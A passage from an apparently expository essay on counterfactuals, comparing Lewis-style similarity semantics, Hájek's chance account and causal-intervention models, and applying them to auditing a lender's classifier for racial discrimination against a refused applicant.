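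The result for the applicant could depend on when the change of group happens. If a small violation could move a person between groups overnight, the closest worlds would be those where the applicant changed group the night before applying. The score would already have formed under group 0's conditions, so it would still be 52. If the groups are races or sexes, an overnight change would presumably take a large violation, affecting the person's body, documents and everyone's memories. Under the first priority, worlds with an earlier change, perhaps before birth, are then closer, and in those worlds employers would have had years to treat the applicant differently.

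Lewis thought that context determines which similarities matter, so no single ordering suits every conversation. One speaker might say that Caesar, as a commander in Korea, would have dropped atom bombs, and another that he would have relied on catapults. Lewis wrote, "It is right to say either, though not to say both together". He thought that listeners charitably choose a context in which the speaker has a chance of being right. That works for friends discussing Caesar, but a bank and an applicant in a legal dispute have no reason to be charitable. The bank will hold the score fixed, while the applicant will hold the background fixed.

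### Hájek's case for chances

Hájek thinks that the whole approach is mistaken, whichever ordering we choose. His argument against "most" has two premises:

1. Some A-world has a chance of coming about if A is true, but isn't among the most similar A-worlds.
2. If a world would have had a chance of coming about, it is not true that it would not have come about.

An account that considers only the most similar worlds implies that the world in the first premise would not have come about, which contradicts the second premise. For example, if someone had tossed the fair coin in Hájek's pocket, it might have landed heads or tails. An ordering that puts the heads worlds closer to the actual world wrongly makes "it would have landed heads" true.

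The lending example has the same problem when people only roughly keep their rank between groups. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, the counterpart has a 34% chance of refusal. But if the ordering puts the world with exactly the same rank closest, it is still true that the lender would have approved the loan.

A defender of Lewis can treat all worlds that have a chance of coming about as equally close. Hájek replies that chance then determines which worlds are close, and "similarity" is just a name for it.

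The problem also arises when an antecedent covers several possibilities. Hájek and nearly everyone he asked think "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false. But the closest worlds may all be Rome worlds, for instance because Rome is easier to reach. Similarly, in an audit of a lender with applicants of several races, "if the applicant had been of a different race, the decision would have been the same" might be true only because the closest worlds all involve the same other race. An auditor can avoid this by testing each race separately, as Kusner and colleagues' definition requires.

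His argument against "similar" starts from the idea that most counterfactuals are hypothetical predictions. When we say "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen", we consider a time when someone could have released it and predict what would have followed. Nobody thinks an ordinary prediction is true because it describes the future most similar to some other course of events, so he sees no reason for similarity to matter when the prediction is hypothetical. Similarity can also mislead us. Suppose you arrive a minute early after a long journey. Getting lost very briefly would have been the smallest departure from what happened, so "if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time" is true on an everyday understanding of similarity. But if the only turning you were likely to miss leads to a long detour, you would probably have arrived late.

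An auditor who matches the features in an application makes the same mistake if the shift model is true. A group 1 applicant with a background of 0.2 has no chance of scoring 52, yet the auditor would treat that score as what would have happened.

Lewis can answer that he never meant everyday similarity. Hájek responds that the further we move from the everyday notion, the more we need an account of what replaces it. If "similarity" stands for some unspecified ordering, the theory makes no predictions about particular counterfactuals, so it can't help with hard cases.

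Lewis's ranking also assumes determinism. For worlds with chance events, he later added that a remarkable coincidence, which he called a quasi-miracle, makes a world less similar to ours even if it breaks no law. Hájek objects that this endorses the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle but 19 would not. Then if an untossed coin had landed heads 19 times in a row, it would not have landed heads on the next toss.

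Hájek proposes to replace similarity with conditional chance. "If A, would C" is true when

chₜ(C | A) = 1,

where chₜ is the chance at a time t shortly, but not too shortly, before the time that A is about. This is demanding. A released cup has some tiny chance of not falling, so it is strictly false that it would have fallen. Hájek accepts this and says that such counterfactuals are approximately true. Hannes Leitgeb, who has a similar account, requires only a very high chance.

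Graded answers would suit an auditor, who could report the counterpart's chance of approval. But the records contain only the approval rate of people who are actually in group 1.

### Combining respects of similarity

In Lewis's account, the overall similarity between worlds is supposed to result from many particular similarities and differences. In *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), Michael Morreau argues that we have no good way to combine them.

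The three worlds in the table show why we can't judge overall similarity just by counting the respects in which a world matches ours. Each world matches ours in two of three respects (score, background and equation), so counting produces a three-way tie. Majority rule can do even worse, by failing to give a coherent overall order. Morreau imagines ranking three people, Alfie, Bozo and Coco, by their similarity to you. From most to least similar, the order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in one respect; Bozo, Coco, Alfie in another; and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in the last. A majority of respects then make Alfie more similar to you than Bozo, Bozo more similar than Coco, and Coco more similar than Alfie.

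This is a version of a paradox about voting, and the general result is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, treat each respect of similarity as a voter who ranks the worlds. They set four conditions for a rule that turns these rankings into an overall order:

- **Weak Pareto:** if one world is more similar to ours than another in every respect, it is more similar overall.
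- **Independence:** the overall order of two worlds depends only on how each respect ranks those two.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single respect always prevails, whatever the other respects are like.

If there are at least three worlds, no rule satisfies all four.

One reply is to accept a dictator. Lewis's 1979 ranking seems to have one, since on a natural reading no amount of matching fact can make up for a large violation of law. Kroedel and Huber answer that the ranking covers only deterministic worlds and standard contexts, and works best for antecedents about specific events. It isn't clear how it would apply to "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Kroedel and Huber think other cases require trade-offs, even if a dictator is acceptable in Nixon's case.

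Morreau gives the example of what Caesar would have done in Korea. If similarity in knowledge of modern weapons always outweighs other similarities, Caesar has a completely modern education in the closest world. It is then false that he would have used some long-forgotten Roman weapon as well as the bomb, although someone could reasonably believe he would have used both.

Kroedel and Huber's own solution is to use numbers in place of mere rankings. Each respect i gives a world w a rank rᵢ(w), a whole number that is higher the less similar w is to ours. The overall rank is a weighted sum,

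r(w) = m₁r₁(w) + … + mₙrₙ(w) − MIN,

where the m's are weights and MIN is a constant that makes the lowest rank zero.

They illustrate this with a department that hires Alice, who has one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, Brenda would have got the job. Now suppose Alice and Brenda have only two articles each. Charlotte is still closer to Alice in books and Brenda in articles, but Charlotte would have got the job. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why a different candidate would be hired. Weights can explain it if a book is worth more than two articles and less than forty.

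Morreau proves that his theorem still holds when similarity is measured numerically, if each respect has its own arbitrary unit and zero point, as temperature scales do. Kroedel and Huber avoid this result because their weights act as exchange rates between respects. Morreau doubts that such rates exist. If someone becomes less like you by gaining a little weight, how much closer to your temperature must they get to make up for it? Kroedel and Huber think the answer is merely vague. One degree clearly wouldn't make up for 100 kilograms, but it's less clear whether it would make up for one kilogram.

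They seem right that a coherent ordering is possible, but an auditor also has to know which one to use. Suppose the changed-score world gets a rank of 10 for its 10-point difference in score, and the other two worlds each get a rank of 1 for their difference in equation or background. The applicant proposes weights of 1 for score and 20 each for equation and background. The changed-score world is then closest, with a total of 10 against 20 for each of the others, and the lender approves. The lender prefers weights of 1, 5 and 5. The other two worlds are then closer, with totals of 5 against 10, and the lender refuses. Both proposals satisfy Kroedel and Huber's conditions. Somebody has to choose the weights, just as somebody has to supply Dwork and colleagues' measure of similarity between people.

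### Morgenbesser's coin and causal independence

Lewis left open whether approximate match should count for little or for nothing. "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why", he wrote. One case he had in mind comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone offers you a bet on heads and you decline. They toss a coin whose outcome is pure chance, and it lands heads. It seems true that if you had taken the bet, you would have won.

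A small violation of law could have made you take the bet on heads. From then on, the world differs from ours, so it can match ours only approximately. The coin can land heads or tails without any further violation. If approximate match counts for nothing, the heads worlds and the tails worlds are equally similar to ours, and it is false that you would have won if you had taken the bet. To make that counterfactual true, we have to give some weight to the fact that the coin actually landed heads.

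A case from Pavel Tichý suggests the opposite. A man always wears his hat in bad weather, and in good weather he leaves it to chance. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. If the weather had been good, he might or might not have been wearing it. But if approximate match has any weight, the closest good-weather worlds are those where he is wearing the hat, as he is in the actual world.

The obvious difference is that your bet has no causal influence on the coin, whereas the weather influences whether the man wears his hat. Many defenders of similarity have therefore proposed counting a matching fact only if it is causally independent of the antecedent. Under this rule, we keep the coin's result when we imagine the bet, but we don't keep the hat when we imagine good weather. Jonathan Schaffer proposed a version of the rule in 2004.

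The refused applicant's case needs this repair even if the shift model is true. Part of the applicant's background may be luck that came after group membership was settled, such as an opening at a good firm. If approximate match doesn't affect closeness, worlds with and without this luck are equally close. The counterpart could then have many different scores, and both "the lender would have approved" and "the lender would have refused" would be false. To get a score of 62, we have to hold the luck fixed because it is causally independent of group, as we do with the coin.

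In the shift model, the score is like the hat: group influences it, so we let it change. In the advertising story, the score is like the coin, so we keep it at 52. With the repair, similarity gives the same answers as an intervention in both cases. But to apply the repair, we have to know which facts depend causally on group, and the arrows in a causal graph represent this dependence.

This would be circular for Lewis, because he analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals and so can't use causation to decide which counterfactuals are true. Philosophers who don't want to reduce causation to something else can accept the circle. Others can deny that you would have won the bet. On Hájek's condition, the claim that you would have won is strictly false, because the chance of heads just before the toss was only one half.

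Whether causation is reducible doesn't matter to an audit, but the repair uses causal knowledge that the auditor hoped to do without. Even a correct list of what depends on group isn't enough to choose between the shift model and the reversal model, since the list is the same for both. The repair also doesn't let the auditor prefer the reversal model's score of 58 to the shift model's 62 on the grounds that 58 is closer to the actual 52, because the score is one of the facts that group affects.

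## What "had this person been of another race" could mean

The intervention and similarity approaches both start from the same antecedent, "if the applicant had belonged to group 1". When the groups are races or sexes, this could mean several different changes to the world, and some critics argue that the change a causal model needs doesn't make sense. So far we have treated the antecedent's meaning as clear and considered only disagreements about what would follow from it.

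According to Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with the American case Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, where the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the worker had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Applied to the refused applicant, this test holds pay fixed, but the applicant's pay might also have been different had they been of another race.

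### Four readings for the refused applicant

"If the applicant had belonged to group 1" could mean at least four different changes. The table shows what each change holds fixed, and the result if the shift model is true and the cut-off stays at 60.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry for group in the applicant's record | The applicant, the rest of the record and the society | 52 | Refuse |
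| The group to which the lender thinks the applicant belongs | The applicant's real group and whole history | 52 | Refuse |
| The applicant's group from birth | The society and the applicant's background factors | 62 | Approve |
| The society's system of categories | The applicant's background factors | 52 to 62 | Depends on the new system |

Changing the record and changing the lender's belief give the same result only because our lender never considers the group. A loan officer who meets customers might ignore the form and go by appearance. We also have to say whose belief changes, because if every employer in the applicant's career had believed the applicant was in group 1, they would have paid more, and the score would have been 62.

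"Had this person been of another race" could mean that the applicant had belonged to group 1 from birth. Employers would treat each group as they do now, but the applicant's life would have gone differently. The score would be 62 in the shift model, 58 in the reversal model and 52 if advertising explains the gap. Kusner and colleagues seem to use this reading in their law-school example, because they let a student's earlier grades change along with race.

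In *Social Dependence*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein calls counterfactuals that contradict social facts "countersocials". Some change the society and not just one person's place in it, such as the claim that El Paso would be wealthier if Mexican-Americans were treated like French-Americans. In a society without the pay gap, our applicant could score 52 if employers treated everyone as they now treat group 0, or 62 if they treated everyone as they now treat group 1. A score halfway between, 57, would still mean a refusal. The lender might also have chosen a different cut-off for such a society.

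Bernstein also distinguishes local countersocials, which concern a single situation such as one meeting, from global ones, which concern a large part of a life. The applicant's complaint looks local because it is about one refusal, but the score reflects years of work and pay. If we evaluate the complaint by supposing that the applicant had been of another race from birth, we therefore have to consider a global change.

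Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that the problem with manipulating race is often that there are too many possible manipulations, not that there are none, as people often say. Weinberger wants researchers to name the one they mean and defend it as a test of discrimination. Weinberger thinks the change from birth is the wrong test for a single hiring decision, because a rejected candidate isn't asking about a whole life as a member of another race, in which the candidate might never have applied. Our applicant could agree that it is the wrong test if the complaint is that the lender dislikes group 0. But if the complaint is that the lender penalises people for what employers did to them, the change from birth is the relevant one, because the readings about the record and the lender's belief keep the score at 52.

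### Modularity and the constructivist objection

Many scholars think race and sex, in the sense we care about, are social constructions, meaning that what makes someone Black or a woman includes social relations and meanings, not only ancestry or anatomy. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal models misrepresent such categories because the models assume modularity. Modularity means each equation describes a separate mechanism, which we could change without changing the others.

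Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. In Pearl's model, sex S affects the choice of department D, and both affect admission A:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, we replace the first equation with one that makes everyone apply to mathematics. Then we compare admissions with S set to male and with S set to female. This works only if g stays the same when we replace f. We therefore assume that an admissions committee would respond to an applicant's sex as it does now, even if women and men were equally likely to choose mathematics.

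Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They call math "a male-y thing", meaning that more men apply and that committees associate mathematics with men. They think such patterns are part of what sex is in our society, so if the patterns disappeared, sex would mean something else and committees might respond to it differently. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A causal model can isolate the effect of a category only if we could change the category, or any feature it affects, and leave the model's other mechanisms alone.
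2. Race and sex are partly made up of the features that such models treat as their effects, such as where people study and work.
3. If a feature is part of what makes a category what it is, we can't change one and leave the other as it was.
4. So a causal model can't isolate the effect of race or sex.

They illustrate the third step with religion. Suppose a model has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. If the model is modular, every Catholic could go to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have all its other effects. But attending Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of it the way a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock.

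For the second step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't what we normally object to as discrimination. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type. They conclude that the social pattern constitutes the category. The example shows that the pattern explains why a category deserves protection. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is part of the category, since a trait could also deserve protection because of what it causes.

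They accept that individuals can depart from the pattern. Clara can be Catholic even though she rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. They object mainly to changes in the category as a whole. Moving one of our lender's applicants to group 1 leaves both groups almost unchanged. In the shift model, moving everyone from group 0 to group 1 raises the approval rate by 34 percentage points. But that would leave nobody in group 0 for employers to underpay, and it isn't clear what belonging to group 1 would then mean. We can keep the 34-point figure if we treat it as an average over moving one person at a time.

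Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already objected to the individual comparison. Her title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan with no collateral, credit or ID. The statistical model she criticises defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between one person's outcomes with and without it, and the person must be otherwise identical when the treatment happens. But race has shaped a person's schooling, work and speech since birth, as well as how other people interpret them, so a white Eddie Murphy at 23 would need a different past. She therefore thinks it is nonsensical to imagine someone changing race and otherwise remaining the same person.

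This seems right about a change at the moment of decision, but Kusner and colleagues' definition also lets everything that race affects change. Given her objection, an auditor can either keep the applicant's history fixed and change only a record of their race or a belief about it, or let the history change, which requires knowing how it would change.

Kohler-Hausmann would replace the counterfactual test with a moral one, under which an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of the category in an objectionable way. Applying this test requires a theory of what the category consists of and of what is fair given that, and she deliberately leaves both open. For our lender, we would ask whether low pay is part of what it means to belong to group 0, and whether it is wrong to lend on that basis. We wouldn't need a counterpart, but we also wouldn't learn whether the applicant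 would have got the loan as a member of another group. Weinberger points out that a complaint of discrimination is weaker if the person would have been treated similarly as a member of another race.

### Perceptions, bundles and idealisations

Defenders of causal models have mostly replied by changing something other than race itself. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race. Everything that happened before that perception then counts as fixed, so the counterfactual doesn't require the applicant to have had a different past. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in the causal inference literature.

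Kohler-Hausmann answers that race affects how decision-makers read credentials, so they don't see neutral credentials and race separately. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree that the proposal only moves the problem. If names and education are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race is also tied to perceiving their name and education.

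Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach requires "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events", which is the more serious limitation for an audit. Our lender does not perceive an applicant's group, so it passes automatically. That result answers an applicant who suspects the lender of prejudice, but not one who objects to the use of a score that employers have lowered.

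Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sticks may have their effects only because of how they fit together, so changing one could change what the others do. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow give no rule for which sticks belong in the bundle. The lender's case depends on such a rule, because a lender that responds to pay is responding to part of the group itself if pay is one of the sticks, but only indirectly to the group if pay is just an effect of it.

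Mossé and colleagues offer a more exact version with two causal models. The detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, while the simpler one contains race. A rule called an alignment assigns each combination of detailed features to a race. They use the analogy of a bird that pecks at anything red. Turning a red object blue also changes its exact shade, but this causes no trouble if colour and shade are in separate models. Likewise, modularity has to hold within each model but not between race and the features that make it up.

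This blocks the conclusion that no causal model can represent race. But it works neatly only if every way of making the same change has the same effect, as when the bird ignores both cyan and turquoise. Mossé and colleagues note that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect as replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", although both change the applicant's most likely race. Our lender doesn't meet this condition, because Group 1 includes people who score 52, whom it refuses, and people who score 62, whom it approves. "Changing the group" therefore has no single effect on the decision until somebody specifies which detailed change to make. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice is partly moral.

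In their example of an in-person hiring test, a man and a woman with equal qualifications both attend the interview in make-up and a skirt. Only gender differs, but the man is breaking a norm that the woman is following. To detect gender discrimination, the test probably has to vary the clothes as well. We know this from our understanding of how gender works, not from a causal model.

Weinberger defends causal models as idealisations that suit some settings. Researchers can leave race alone and change a signal of it, such as a name. A painting's authenticity is also a social construction in the sense that its value depends on what people care about. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Researchers have tested police traffic stops without changing any signal themselves, by comparing stops during the day with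 stops at night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day is evidence that officers take race into account.

A signal can therefore reveal unequal treatment without showing what race is or why the treatment is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the pavement for them. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand royalty. Weinberger agrees, but says that giving a Non-Royal a cape and a stick is still a good way to find out whether people treat the two groups differently.

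The idealisation fails when nearly everything is a signal. Some academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man speaking Hillary Clinton's words and a woman speaking Donald Trump's, both copying the original gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so it is hard to say what the performance measured. Weinberger concludes that causal questions make most sense in narrow, well-defined settings. A classifier with few inputs seems to be such a setting, though if most of them are proxies, an auditor faces the same question of which ones to change.

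In *Is race a cause?* (2013), Alexandre Marcellesi goes further than Weinberger and suggests that we can't explain racial discrimination unless race is a cause.

### Whether similarity avoids the objection

We don't replace an equation when we use Lewis's truth condition, so we don't need modularity. We look for the closest worlds where the applicant belongs to group 1. If belonging to group 1 involves certain social relations, the applicant has them in those worlds, so we don't have to imagine a person who changes race and stays otherwise identical. This avoids the first step of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument.

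The constructivist objection doesn't determine what the applicant would score as a member of group 1, though. Even if higher pay is part of what defines the group, about 21% of its members score below 52, so we can coherently imagine the applicant in group 1 with a score of either 52 or 62.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider both approaches and conclude that neither is safe to use until its users have made their assumptions explicit. They discuss Nora, who is Latina and has been refused a mortgage. Before we ask whether she would have got it if she had not been Latina, they want answers to questions such as these:

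- What is race, why do we accept that view of it, and whom did we consult?
- Why do we use possible worlds or a causal model, and would the answer change if we switched?
- What makes one world similar to another in this context, and what justifies keeping almost everything about Nora fixed except her race?
- What do we lose by turning race into a variable, and does the way race works in society conflict with changing it?
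- Could our view of race do harm, for example by undermining efforts against racial injustice?

The question about switching matters for our lender because an intervention can lead to the opposite decision from an ordering that matches the features in the application. Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that nobody has worked out how Lewis's 1979 ranking applies to social facts, for instance what would count as a big violation.

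Their stronger claim, that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with a biological view of race, is less convincing. They assume that the test keeps everything else about the person the same, but the standard definition does not. Mossé and colleagues have also since described a causal model that allows race to be partly social. The questions are still useful to an auditor who rejects the stronger claim.

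Bernstein shares the doubt about Lewis's ranking. Small violations of physical law are a natural way to change whether an alarm clock rings, but they don't obviously measure distance between societies. Bernstein's example is people calling Barack Obama "articulate" during the 2008 campaign. Imagining the same man with less melanin isn't enough to tell whether people would have said this if he hadn't been Black. Bernstein thinks we also vary his name, his self-presentation and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago. An auditor who matched as many features as possible would keep all three fixed.

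There may also be no possible world where the antecedent is true. Some philosophers think that gender or race is essential to a person, so nobody without it could be that person. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. Bernstein objects that some of these counterfactuals are plainly false. It may be true that if a certain woman had not been Black, the police would not have stopped her, but it is false that the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would then have bloomed more quickly.

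Bernstein adds that an attribute could be essential to some people but not to others, and calls this impossibility variance. Under Lewis's rule, two applicants with identical files could then get different audit results because only one of them could have belonged to the other group.

Bernstein proposes including impossible worlds in the comparison. Some of them have to count as closer to ours than some possible worlds. For example, a world where Donald Trump is a woman seems closer than one where Prince William won the 2016 election. An auditor then doesn't need to decide which traits are essential to which people. But Bernstein doesn't offer a full account of how to rank these worlds, so the auditor still has no reason to prefer a score of 62 to one of 52.

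Lewis instead denied that anyone exists in more than one world. On his view, when we say that someone could have been different, we mean that another world contains a person who resembles them closely enough, whom he called their counterpart. That makes it easier to find the applicant in group 1, but we now have to judge how similar people are as well as how similar worlds are.

Weinberger thinks that personal identity is a distraction. If we could change race independently of a person's other properties, it wouldn't matter whether the result was the same person. It makes no difference to a classifier's output, which depends only on the profile. But when other properties have to change too, an auditor must decide which ones to carry over, and ideas about what makes someone the same person affect that decision. If the auditor thinks that parents matter most, the counterpart has the applicant's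 parents and belongs to group 1 for some other reason, such as adoption or a different boundary between the groups. If the auditor thinks that ability and ambition matter more, the counterpart can have different parents, and may have grown up with more money and gone to a better school. These two counterparts could easily have scores on opposite sides of the lender's cut-off.

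## Removing interventions while keeping causal information

Even if the refused applicant and the lender agree on what "if the applicant had belonged to group 1" means, they can evaluate it in two ways, by intervening on a causal model or by looking for the closest worlds. The logician Baltag (2023) said in a talk that the relationship between the two approaches "has remained murky", but parts of it are now clear. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed how to define causes without interventions, but an auditor who uses either definition still needs information about what depends on what.

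### Closeness as a count of interventions

David Galles and Judea Pearl worked out in 1998 how to derive a similarity ordering from a causal model. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025), this ordering places one world closer to ours than another if fewer local interventions separate it from ours. A local intervention sets a single variable.

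In the shift model, one intervention that moves the refused applicant to group 1 raises the score from 52 to 62. Keeping the score at 52 would require a second intervention. The world with a score of 62 is therefore closer to the actual case, and the lender approves the applicant there. In the reversal model, counting interventions in the same way makes the world with a score of 58 closer, because the ordering of worlds depends on the model's equations.

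Galles and Pearl concluded that acyclic causal models (those without feedback) put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's own. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, replied that their argument supports the opposite conclusion. Galles and Pearl had shown that causal models satisfy the axioms of Lewis's logic that they considered relevant, and also reversibility, an axiom that Lewis's logic lacks. So Lewis's logic allows some patterns of counterfactuals that no acyclic causal model can produce.

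Halpern gives an abstract example with three yes-or-no variables, which we can turn into a lending case. An applicant is in group 0, is badly paid and lives in a poor area. Suppose that someone's ordering of worlds makes all of these true:

- If the applicant had been in group 1 and well paid, they would have lived in a good area.
- If the applicant had been in group 1 and lived in a good area, they would have been well paid.
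- If the applicant had been in group 1, they would still have been badly paid.

Lewis's conditions permit this. In the closest group 1 world nothing else changes, and in the next closest both pay and area improve. In an acyclic model, however, pay and area can't each affect the other. If area doesn't affect pay, then by the second statement the applicant would have been well paid in group 1 regardless of area, which contradicts the third. If instead pay doesn't affect area, a similar contradiction follows. An auditor who ranks worlds by hand could therefore produce a ranking that fits no acyclic causal model.

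Halpern proved that the match becomes exact if we consider only orderings that are acyclic in a corresponding sense. To turn a causal model into such an ordering, he treats every combination of variable values as a world. The closest world where a variable has a new value is the one the equations produce when an intervention sets the variable to that value and leaves the background unchanged.

His example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either is enough to start a fire, the forest still burns in the closest world without the match, but if a fire needs both, the forest doesn't burn there. The actual facts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which world is closest without knowing the equation.

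This result leaves out antecedents containing "or". Halpern's example is the claim that a losing candidate would have won if he had picked another running mate or spent his campaign money better. It isn't obvious which intervention would make that antecedent true. Galles and Pearl thought they could ignore the axioms about such antecedents. But Halpern found a formula without "or" that we can prove only with one of those axioms. The formula fails in some causal models with feedback, even though the equations in those models always have exactly one solution.

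The philosopher Jiji Zhang identified a class of causal models, called solution-conservative models, that satisfy the principles of Lewis's logic. Equations with feedback can have several solutions. In a solution-conservative model, setting a variable to a value it already has in some solution never creates a new solution. *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models* (2023) later gave exact conditions for translating a causal model into a Lewis-style model. According to the same paper, a model whose equations always have one solution fits Stalnaker's version, with its single closest world, exactly when it contains no cycle of counterfactual dependence.

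Cycles could easily arise in a model of an applicant's life. Pay affects where people can afford to live, and where they live affects which jobs they can reach. An auditor can avoid the cycle by using a separate variable for each age, so that pay at 25 affects area at 30, which affects pay at 35. The two approaches then agree, but the auditor has to know even more about how the applicant's pay and address changed over time.

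### Supposing something that is already true

Even without feedback, the two approaches come apart when one counterfactual contains another. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals*, extended the causal approach to cover these cases and found that it makes modus ponens invalid. Modus ponens is the inference from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out the counterexample. A captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, the soldier shoots, and the prisoner dies. Consider this argument:

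1. If the soldier had shot, then even if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died.
2. The soldier did shoot.
3. So if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died.

Both premises seem true, but the conclusion seems false, because a loyal soldier wouldn't have shot without an order.

Interventions explain why. To evaluate the first premise, we replace the equation "the soldier shoots if and only if the captain gives the order" with "the soldier shoots". This changes no facts, because the soldier did shoot, but the soldier no longer responds to orders, so taking away the order doesn't save the prisoner. When we evaluate the conclusion, we keep the soldier's original equation. On Lewis's account, by contrast, the closest world where the soldier shot is our own, so the first premise is true only if the conclusion is.

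A lender could use an argument of the same form. If the applicant had scored 52, then if the applicant had belonged to group 1, the lender would have refused. The applicant did score 52. So if the applicant had belonged to group 1, the lender would have refused. On the causal approach, the first premise is true in the shift model, because setting the score to 52 disconnects it from group. But the conclusion is false, because the counterpart scores 62. On Lewis's account, with an ordering that puts the score of 62 closest, the argument is valid but its first premise is false. Either way, the lender hasn't shown that the decision would have been the same.

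In *Interventionist Counterfactuals and the Nearness of Worlds*, Stern (2021) tries to reconcile Briggs's result with the idea of nearness. On the standard reading of counterfactuals, giving up modus ponens means giving up weak centering, the principle that no world is nearer to ours than ours is. Stern considers that principle self-evident, so he instead revises how nested counterfactuals use nearness.

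The revision adapts a proposal by Vann McGee, in which we judge statements under a set of hypotheses. We add the outer antecedent to the set, then the inner one, and look at the nearest worlds where all the hypotheses hold. For the first premise about the soldier, the set contains both "the soldier shot" and "the captain did not give the order", so the prisoner dies. For the conclusion, the set contains only "the captain did not give the order". Our world is still nearest to itself, but a true hypothesis can make a difference because it stays in the set when we then suppose something else. If a later hypothesis directly contradicts an earlier one, we remove the earlier one.

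*Causal Counterfactuals Are Not Interventionist Counterfactuals* (Fisher, 2017) offers another response to Briggs's example and gives counterexamples to theories that rely strictly on interventions.

### States made of facts and rules

The soldier's case suggests that a world needs to include more than its facts, since two situations can have the same facts but different rules. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues include both facts and rules in their definition of closeness. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, had earlier combined structural equations with a ranking of how normal different worlds are. Huber's single ordering satisfied two constraints that made Lewis's 1979 priorities formally precise. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' definition doesn't require a ranking of normality.

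In Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' semantics, a state S is a pair (C, V). The causal base C is a set of rules written as logical formulas, such as "y if and only if q". The valuation V is the set of basic statements that are true. Every rule in C must be true given V.

Let S be the actual state, and let S′ = (C′, V′) and S″ = (C″, V″) be two alternatives. S′ is at least as close to S as S″ is if

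C ∩ C″ ⊆ C ∩ C′ and V Δ V′ ⊆ V Δ V″,

where V Δ V′ is the set of statements on which V and V′ disagree. In words, S′ must keep every actual rule that S″ keeps, and every fact that changes in S′ must also change in S″. A state is closest if it makes the antecedent true and no other state that does so is strictly closer. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest states. "If A were true, C might be true" holds when C is true in at least one of them. An antecedent can also mention rules, so we can ask what would happen if A were true and a particular rule were still in the base.

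They illustrate this with a video game that has the rule that pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key and the character is standing still. If the player pressed key 3, the character might jump, but it isn't true that it would. This is because the rule holds and the character jumps in one closest state, while in another the rule is gone and the character stays where it was, which preserves one more fact. If we add to the antecedent that the rule stays in the base, the character would jump.

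Under this definition, a state counts as closer only if it does at least as well on both rules and facts, so we don't have to weigh similarity in rules against similarity in facts. Lewis wanted an ordering in which we can compare any two worlds, but here we often can't. As a result, many counterfactuals come out as "might" where we expected "would".

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues say their semantics makes Lewis's idea of a small miracle precise by treating it as a minimal change to the causal base that allows the antecedent to be true. This requires no intervention, because we only compare states, some of which lack a rule, instead of replacing the rule with a command that sets a variable.

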